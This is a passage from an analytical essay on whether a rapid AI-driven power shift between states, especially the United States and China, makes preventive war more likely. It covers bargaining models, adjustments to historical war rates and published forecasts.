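A faster shift shortens the dangerous period, but in the bargaining model it can also raise the risk of war in each year. If the rising side's chance of winning grows from 0.3 to 0.9 over 30 years, it gains 0.02 a year. If the same change takes three years, it gains 0.20 a year, and the declining side attacks at its first opportunity. The case for a fast shift is stronger for wars that the shift does not cause, such as one that starts with an accident at sea, but only if the danger subsides once the transition is over.

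### Whether speed brings clarity

In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her 2025 essay in the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long wait before AGI arrives, when governments will be unsure what their rivals can do or intend and may assume the worst. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster and more visible progress would leave less time for such mistakes.

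Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. It could forecast how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. If rival governments used similar simulations, they might agree more often about the consequences of a military move.

She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, though systems with some of its abilities may arrive sooner. She also assumes that governments and leading companies can observe signs of each other's progress, such as test results and the amount of computing power used in training. They would not need to see the underlying code or data.

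Her argument for shortening the ambiguous period assumes that it would otherwise last decades. If Brundage's forecast for 2027 is even roughly right, little of that period is left to shorten.

Transparency may be harder to achieve when countries are racing. Kreps accepts that a country that reveals its progress could lose ground to one that hides it, and that a government hoping for a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy. She suggests tracking computing power and energy use, which would require less intrusive inspections. Brundage says companies have been moving in the other direction. Two years before he wrote, they sometimes held back new models for many months, but by 2025 they reported outside testing that lasted only days or weeks.

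In the terms of bargaining theory, Kreps's argument is about private information, which can cause war. But removing private information does not solve a commitment problem. In the three-year example, both sides know exactly how power will change once the shift begins, and the declining side still attacks. Uncertainty can even preserve peace, for example if a state decides to wait because it thinks a dangerous shift is only 40 percent likely.

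Visible progress also weakens the argument from surprise, because a rival that can see the shift happening reacts sooner. In the example, if better information cut the rival's reaction time from 12 months to three, the six-month shift would cause war too. Visibility might instead deter the rising side from starting a military programme, but that is less likely with AI that companies can sell.

### Paying with the new wealth

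AI might make the rising country so rich that it could easily compensate its rival. This could prevent war only if the rising country has the money before its power grows too much, and if its rival values money enough to accept the loss of power.

In the three-year example, the declining side would need an extra payment at month 12, worth about one year of the territory's yield, to make peace as good as attacking. The rising side would be willing to pay this, since peace is worth far more to it than war. It would have to spread the payments over about five months, because the declining side could otherwise take the money and attack anyway. After those five months, the shift would be far enough along that the declining side would no longer gain from attacking. If the declining side could foresee the shift and attack at the outset, the payment would have to be worth about 3.5 years of the territory's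 yield.

A government might be able to pay its rival in time if its AI companies became highly profitable before their technology transformed the armed forces. If most of the wealth came later, a promise to share it would be as hard to believe as any other promise. Economic growth also pays for weapons, so the wealth and the military advantage might come at the same time.

Wealth can also discourage war by giving both countries more to lose. If war would end the boom and destroy 40 percent of what is at stake instead of 20, none of the three shifts in the table would cause war.

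But money may not be enough. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay in the newsletter Strange Cities, argues that many people and institutions want power for its own sake and might reject a deal that gave them only a share of the benefits. It therefore recommends agreements that also share power over AI. Such agreements take longer to design than a payment, and the countries would have to keep them in force after one of them had become much stronger.

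### When resistance looks hopeless

The bargaining model predicts that the weaker side will concede without fighting once the shift is complete, mainly because relative power is then stable rather than because the weaker side has too little chance of winning. Two states of equal strength can also avoid war if their relative power is stable.

The declining side has more reason to attack early if the shift would leave it in a hopeless position. If a six-month shift would raise the rising side's chance of winning to 0.7, the declining side should attack beforehand only if it thinks the shift is more than about 65 percent likely. If the shift would make the rising side certain to win, that threshold falls to 37 percent.

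The weaker side also has to know that it is weaker. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* acknowledges that a fast takeoff could leave one country knowing far more than the other about its own capabilities. Suppose the six-month shift happens in secret. The rising side knows that it has a 0.9 chance of winning and demands at least 0.72 of the territory. Its rival still thinks that chance is 0.3 and will concede no more than 0.44, so no division satisfies both. Even if a shift is too fast and secret to provoke a preventive attack, the rising side could therefore still start a war.

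It could avoid this by showing its rival what it can do, for instance with a weapons test. But *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that using some technological advantages, even on a small scale, gives a state's opponents a chance to learn and respond.

A weaker state may refuse to concede even when it understands its position. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the United States lost to North Vietnam and the Taliban despite its unchallenged superiority. Both cared more about the outcome than the United States did, and both held out without nuclear weapons.

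### Less time to find a deal

The bargaining model assumes that states can find and agree on a settlement as soon as one exists. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that the only peaceful arrangements may be so complicated and unfamiliar that leaders cannot identify or trust them in time. If negotiating and verifying a deal took two years, the countries in the 30-year example could manage it easily. In the three-year example, the declining side would be ready to attack a year before the deal could be completed.

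Brundage notes that the United States and the Soviet Union took many years to develop the ideas, contacts and agreements that made their rivalry more stable. They set up a hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thinks a crisis is likely if AI leaves governments much less time.

He also warns of a *flash war*, in which automated weapons respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before people can stop it. He compares it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. This danger comes from the speed of the weapons, so a flash war could break out even between countries whose relative strength was not changing. A rapid power shift might make a flash war more likely by pushing armies to use automated weapons before testing them properly.

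*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes a related danger in wars where great powers support opposing sides. Autonomous weapons might attack a great power's forces by mistake, and the fighting might escalate faster than diplomats could respond. The paper describes it as only somewhat likely that this would raise the overall risk of great-power war, since AI could also help leaders manage a crisis.

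More time would help only if governments used it well. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* favours a lasting slowdown in AI progress but expresses more doubt about a temporary pause, because progress might be even faster afterwards, especially if some countries had kept working in secret.

### Who has modelled this

No published model appears to compare the length of a power shift with the rival's reaction time and calculate the chance of war. IAPS describes the pattern in words, and the figures in the example above come from applying the earlier bargaining model to an assumed delay.

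In Bas and Coe's 2016 model of nuclear programmes, a slightly faster programme makes war less likely, while a much faster one usually makes it more likely. This finding supports both the argument from surprise and the main objection to it. But the model does not show that the risk falls again when the shift is extremely fast.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to slow down but cannot see each other's latest systems until after a delay. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because a company that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The same could happen between states, so a long reaction time might avert a preventive war while encouraging the race that creates the danger. The companies in the model, however, compete for profits, share the risk of a disaster, and cannot go to war.

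### Peace without safety

A power shift can be disastrous for the declining side even without war. In the six-month example, the declining side keeps 0.28 of the territory, compared with 0.76 had power not shifted. It would keep only 0.08 if the rising side set the terms. In both cases the declining side avoids war because it expects to lose even more by fighting.

Czechoslovakia was in a similar position in March 1939. Germany had already taken its border defences after the Munich agreement. Hitler told President Emil Hácha that German troops were about to invade, and Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha gave in. The troops occupied the Czech lands almost without resistance, so anyone counting wars would record this as peace.

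*AI and the Probability of Conflict* accepts that a fast takeoff might prevent war through persuasion or coercion, but warns that states with unchecked power have rarely been benign. IAPS is somewhat less pessimistic. Even if the United States were certain to defeat China, a confrontation would interrupt trade and divert resources from a booming economy, and American cities would be at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. The United States might therefore choose to leave China alone, but China would have to rely on that choice.

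## Adjusting historical war rates for speed

A forecaster can start from a *base rate*, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred, and adjust it for what is different now. Suppose 40 percent of past power transitions led to war and a typical one lasted 40 years, while a shift driven by AI would take 4 years. These inputs are illustrative, as are all others in the calculations that follow except those taken from published forecasts.

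### Risk per year and risk per transition

If the risk was the same every year, a 40 percent risk of war over 40 years means a yearly risk of about 1.3 percent. A 98.7 percent chance of peace each year, multiplied over 40 years, gives about a 60 percent chance of no war.

If that yearly risk still applies, a 4-year transition carries a total risk of 5 percent. If the total risk stays at 40 percent, the yearly risk rises to about 12 percent. The same historical record can therefore support the claim that shortening the transition cuts the total risk of war to an eighth, or that it makes each year about nine times as dangerous.

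*Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, uses the yearly method. It counts about two wars between great powers per century over the past 500 years, which gives a risk of 2 percent per year and about 80 percent over 80 years. It warns that the real risk changes over time and that one year is not independent of the next. It also converts a 45 percent risk over 77 years into 22 percent by 2050, although a constant yearly risk gives about 19 percent.

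Which total makes sense depends on why wars start. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a navigation error took an American spy plane into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. Accidents like this can happen in any tense year, so a 4-year transition should produce roughly a tenth as many as a 40-year one. But in a preventive war the declining side fights over the shift itself, and a very patient state has much the same reason to fight whether the shift takes 4 years or 40.

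The table shows how much more dangerous each moment of a 4-year transition would have to be to produce a given total risk.

| Danger at any given moment, compared with past transitions | Risk per year | Risk over 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.3% | 5% |
| 2 times | 2.5% | 10% |
| 5 times | 6.2% | 23% |
| 10 times | 12% | 40% |
| 20 times | 23% | 64% |

When a transition is ten times as short, its total risk rises only if the danger at each moment grows more than tenfold.

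The forecaster also has to decide when to start and stop counting, since the years before the shift may be dangerous too. If leaders worry about the shift for three years before it begins, the dangerous period lasts seven years, and the same yearly rate implies an almost 9 percent chance of war instead of 5.

A fast transition also leaves more of the 40 years after it ends. Suppose the risk of war falls to 0.5 percent a year once power has stopped shifting. Over the full 40 years, the chance of war with a 4-year transition is 21 percent if the old yearly rate applied during the transition, and 50 percent if the old total risk did. With the slow transition, it is 40 percent.

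### Wars that the base rate already includes

The base rate of war in past power transitions includes wars caused by commitment problems and wars with other causes, such as a navigation error. A forecaster who thinks speed makes commitment-problem wars three times as likely should triple only the rate of those wars, because a faster shift in power does not make a navigation error more likely.

If commitment problems caused a third of past wars, tripling the rate of those wars and leaving the rest unchanged multiplies the overall rate by 2/3 + 3 × 1/3, or 1.67. The yearly risk rises from 1.3 to 2.1 percent, and the 4-year risk from 5 to about 8 percent. Tripling the rate of all wars would raise the 4-year risk to 14 percent.

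If a fraction s of past wars came from commitment problems and speed multiplies the rate of those wars by m, the overall war rate is multiplied by 1 − s + sm. With m = 3, this factor is 1.2 if commitment problems caused 10 percent of the wars and 2.2 if they caused 60 percent. In the count of wars by motive described earlier, about 29 percent were pre-emptive or preventive, but that count covered wars between all kinds of states.

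The same formula can combine the yearly and total methods. If accidents and other causes keep their yearly rate while preventive wars keep their total risk per transition, preventive wars become ten times as likely at any given moment. The factor is then 4, and the risk over 4 years is 18 percent.

The multiplier m should also be measured relative to the average past shift, because some past shifts were fast. If half of them were fast, and fast shifts were three times as likely as slow ones to cause preventive war, the average past shift was twice as likely as a slow one to do so. A new fast shift would therefore be only 1.5 times as likely as the average to cause preventive war. If commitment problems account for a third of wars, the overall war rate would rise by a factor of only 1.17.

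### Building the estimate from its parts

A forecaster can also ignore past transitions and estimate the probability of each step that leads to a preventive war over AI. For such a war to start, leaders must expect a power shift above the threshold for war, see it in time to act, believe that force would stop it or delay it long enough, and choose war over the alternatives.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
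|---|---|---|
| Leaders expect a shift above the threshold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| They see it in time | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| They believe force would stop it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| They choose war | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All four | 0.9% | 10% |

Multiplying the steps gives an added risk of war of about 0.9 percentage points with the low estimates and about 10 points with the high ones, on top of the risk from other causes. Each high estimate is at most twice its low counterpart, but together they make the result eleven times as large.

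Each probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, the chance that leaders would choose war should be the chance for leaders who have already concluded that a dangerous shift is coming and that an attack would work. That is much higher than the chance that a randomly chosen government would attack.

Ignoring these links can make the estimate far too low. Suppose a rival's government is equally likely to be alarmed or sceptical about AI. The four chances are 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.35 for an alarmed government, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 for a sceptical one. Averaging each step across the two governments gives the low estimates in the table, which multiply to a risk of 0.9 percent. But the alarmed government's risk is 6.1 percent and the sceptical one's is almost zero, so the true average is about 3.1 percent.

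A faster shift can also make one step more likely and another less likely. If it raised the first chance from 0.3 to 0.6 but cut the chance of seeing the shift in time from 0.5 to 0.2, the added risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.7 percentage points.

The first step depends as much on belief as on technology. Clark summarizes the work of Burdette and Demelash by saying that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments: they can explain how much AI might change the world, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability once they arrive. If better-informed leaders became twice as likely to expect a dangerous shift, the low estimate would double to 1.8 percent, even with no change in the technology.

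The four steps describe a country trying to stop a rival from getting ahead. Burdette and Demelash consider war to preserve a monopoly on AGI relatively more likely, so the leading country needs a separate calculation. If its chances at the four steps were 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, that would add 1.7 percentage points, for a total of about 2.6.

Estimates of this kind also depend on how many steps the forecaster splits the path to war into. Adding a fifth step with a chance of 0.5 would halve the result, even if the original "choose war" step already covered it. The list leaves out other ways AI could cause war, such as sabotage that escalates or a leader who attacks from overconfidence, so the product is not an upper limit.

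### Comparing the two methods

The four-step estimate covers preventive war over AI, so adding it to a base rate that already includes preventive wars could count some of them twice. In the table, it therefore replaces the third of the base rate attributed to commitment problems. This assumes that AI is the only power shift that could cause a preventive war. If slower economic shifts could too, the last two figures would be about 6 and 15 percent.

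| Method | Risk of war over 4 years |
|---|---|
| Past yearly rate, unchanged | 5% |
| Past rate with preventive wars tripled | 8% |
| Past rate with the total risk of preventive war unchanged | 18% |
| Other causes plus the low four-step estimate | 4% |
| Other causes plus the high four-step estimate | 13% |

The low inputs imply that a preventive war would be about half as likely per year as in past transitions, so the low estimate falls below the unchanged historical rate. That could be right if nuclear weapons and uncertain intelligence discourage attacks. The high inputs imply that a war would be about six times as likely per year. The four steps would have to multiply to about 5 percent to match the tripling.

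A forecaster who accepts both the tripling and the low inputs therefore has to change one of them. She might have overlooked how much harder it is to destroy an AI project than to defeat a nineteenth-century army, or wrongly treated the four steps as independent.

### Published forecasts of a war between the United States and China

In November 2025, 575 volunteer forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance at 15 percent in *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021). The forecast on that question had been 9 percent in December 2024, with a range of 5 to 20 percent, and 80,000 Hours recorded 17 percent in June 2023. A separate question about active warfare before 2027 stood at 2.5 percent in November 2025. The table converts each forecast as if the risk were constant.

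| Date of forecast | Forecast | Risk per year | Risk over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 17% before 2035 | 1.6% | 6% |
| December 2024 | 9% before 2035 | 0.9% | 4% |
| November 2025 | 15% before 2035 | 1.8% | 7% |
| November 2025 | 2.5% before 2027 | 2.2% | 9% |

These figures are close to the lower results from both methods, but this does not confirm the assumed base rate of 40 percent. The forecasts also moved too much to test the correction for speed, because the yearly risk they implied almost doubled between December 2024 and November 2025, more than the correction's factor of 1.67.

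Some of the forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In November 2025, Metaculus showed the same 15 percent chance of war before 2035 and before 2050. If both questions define war in the same way, these forecasts imply no risk between 2035 and 2050. Only 60 people had answered the 2050 question, so the figures probably match because different groups of forecasters answered each question.

The forecasts presumably include whatever danger the forecasters see in AI, so it would be wrong to add the full four-step estimate to them, but they can serve as a check on it. If the total risk before 2035 is 15 percent and a preventive war over AI accounts for 10 percentage points, Taiwan and all other causes together account for only about 5. Anyone who accepts the high inputs must therefore believe that these other dangers are small, that the AI shift will mostly come after 2035, or that the forecasters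 have underestimated the danger from AI. The low estimate leaves about 14 points for the other causes.

TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) reported in June that traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 at 15.5 percent. If the United States had an even chance of joining such a war, its risk of war with China over about eighteen months would be almost 8 percent, far higher than the Metaculus forecasts.

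The market price may be too high because traders have only a weak incentive to correct it. A trader who thought the true chance of an invasion was 5 percent could expect to gain about 12 percent by betting against it, but would have to leave the money in the market until the end of 2027. Traders had exchanged less than $1 million on the question.

Expert surveys give more alarming results, partly because they measure something else. For the Atlantic Council think tank's *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) asked 447 geopolitical experts what they expected over the next ten years. More than 40 percent expected a world war, and 43 percent of those, or about 17 percent of all respondents, thought it would most likely start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea.

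That 17 percent is a share of people, not a probability, although it looks like the Metaculus forecasts. If 40 percent of experts thought a world war 55 percent likely and the rest thought it 2 percent likely, their average estimate would be about 23 percent. If the two groups instead said 90 and 40 percent, the average would be 60 percent, even though the same share of experts would expect war.

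*Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares 2025) reports that American foreign policy experts saw an even chance of a severe crisis over Taiwan in 2026 and considered an armed clash in the South China Sea unlikely. About 620 of the 15,000 people invited took part. If such a Taiwan crisis broke out every other year, only about one in 28 would have to lead to war to produce the 1.8 percent yearly risk from Metaculus. The survey leaves out broad technological trends because they are too hard to judge over a year, so it offers no evidence on whether AI makes war more likely.

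The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong expects the risk of direct war between the United States and China to fall by 2035, while competition over digital technology and AI grows. According to The East is Read's *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (2026), he scored his previous set of predictions himself and judged 82.3 percent of them accurate. But a good record on many kinds of question is weak evidence of skill at predicting a rare event like war, since anyone who had predicted peace between the two countries every year since the Korean War would have been right every time.

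### What should change the estimate

Forecasters can estimate the effect of an event by giving the chance of war both with it and without it. Metaculus has a pair of such questions about American sea-launched cruise missiles. Its forecasters gave a 10 percent chance of a war with China before 2035 if the condition was met and 4 percent if it was not. Only six people took part, and the difference might not show that the missiles cause war, since a government that already expects war has more reason to buy them. A similar pair about a rapid advance in AI would address the effect of speed more directly than the general forecasts do.

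Without such questions, a forecaster can decide in advance which observations would change each step.

| Step | Should raise the chance | Should lower the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders expect a dangerous shift | Intelligence estimates predict a lasting lead, or a country learns to track missile submarines reliably | Rivals keep matching new models within months, or armed forces adopt AI slowly |
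| They see it in time | Governments obtain reliable reports on training runs | Companies keep their best models secret |
| They believe force would stop it | One or two sites become essential to the project | Developers spread their computers over many protected sites |
| They choose war | Leaders expect a short, limited war, or talks collapse | The rising side makes payments in advance, or both sides protect their nuclear weapons better |

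Suppose satellite images show a country rehearsing strikes on data centres, and that it would be twice as likely to do this if its leaders believed such strikes would work than if they did not. An estimate of 0.3 for that step should then rise to 0.46, and the low result should rise from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. If most armed forces would hold such exercises anyway, the images should change both figures much less.

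Some observations affect two steps. Resilience, which Frelinger and Mueller recommend for the American AI industry, should make a rival less confident that force would work. But a rival that sees a government suddenly move computers into bunkers may conclude that the project is more important than it had thought. If the move raised the first chance from 0.3 to 0.4 and cut the third from 0.3 to 0.2, the result would fall from 0.9 percent to 0.8 percent. Protecting all large data centres as a matter of routine, years before any breakthrough, would give a rival less reason to draw that conclusion.

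Similarly, better intelligence helps leaders see a shift in time, but it may also show them that no dangerous shift is coming. If Mazarr is right that such intelligence is too unreliable to justify a war, improving it would mainly calm governments that had assumed the worst. A forecaster should therefore ask what the new intelligence is likely to show before raising the second chance.

### Whether to raise, keep or lower the estimate

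The best argument for raising the estimate is that AI could cause a shift in power large and fast enough to make war unavoidable, and such shifts were rare in the past. If only 5 percent of past transitions involved such a shift but 20 percent of AI-driven ones would, the risk of preventive war per transition would be 15 percentage points higher, however short the transition. This matters for people who want their country to reach superintelligence first because they expect it to bring a decisive military advantage, since a rival that shares their belief has a strong reason to resist.

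This argument relies on the jump from 5 to 20 percent, for which there is no direct evidence. Rival leaders would also have to share the belief, and nuclear weapons raise the threshold for war so far that even a very large shift in power might not cross it.

Keeping the historical rate unchanged makes more sense if the effects of having less time for concessions and less time to react could roughly cancel out. Errors in the base rate may matter more than either effect. If the true risk per transition were anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, the unchanged yearly rate would give between 2 and 9 percent over 4 years, a wider range than the correction from 5 to 8 percent. But uncertainty about the base rate does not justify omitting a correction whose direction is known, so the case for leaving the rate unchanged depends on how much doubt there is about the direction.

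The first reason to lower the estimate is the long peace between great powers. 80,000 Hours calculates that a yearly risk of 2 percent would have given only a 20 percent chance of avoiding another great power war in the roughly 80 years since 1945. If the risk had fallen to 0.5 percent, the chance would have been 67 percent. Someone who considered both rates equally likely in 1945 should now think there is about a 23 percent chance that the 2 percent rate still applies, which gives an average risk of 0.8 percent a year. Nuclear weapons are one plausible reason for such a fall, and they would also discourage a preventive war over AI. However, a forecaster whose base rate already accounts for the long peace should not lower it again for that reason, and a technology that threatened nuclear deterrence could bring the old risk back.

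A short transition would also leave fewer years for accidents, and an attack on a rival's AI might achieve too little to be worth the danger. AI might ease the commitment problem if both countries placed some of their weapons under a system that neither controlled and that could enforce an agreement. But both sides would have to trust that system before the shift began, when they would know least about how it behaved.
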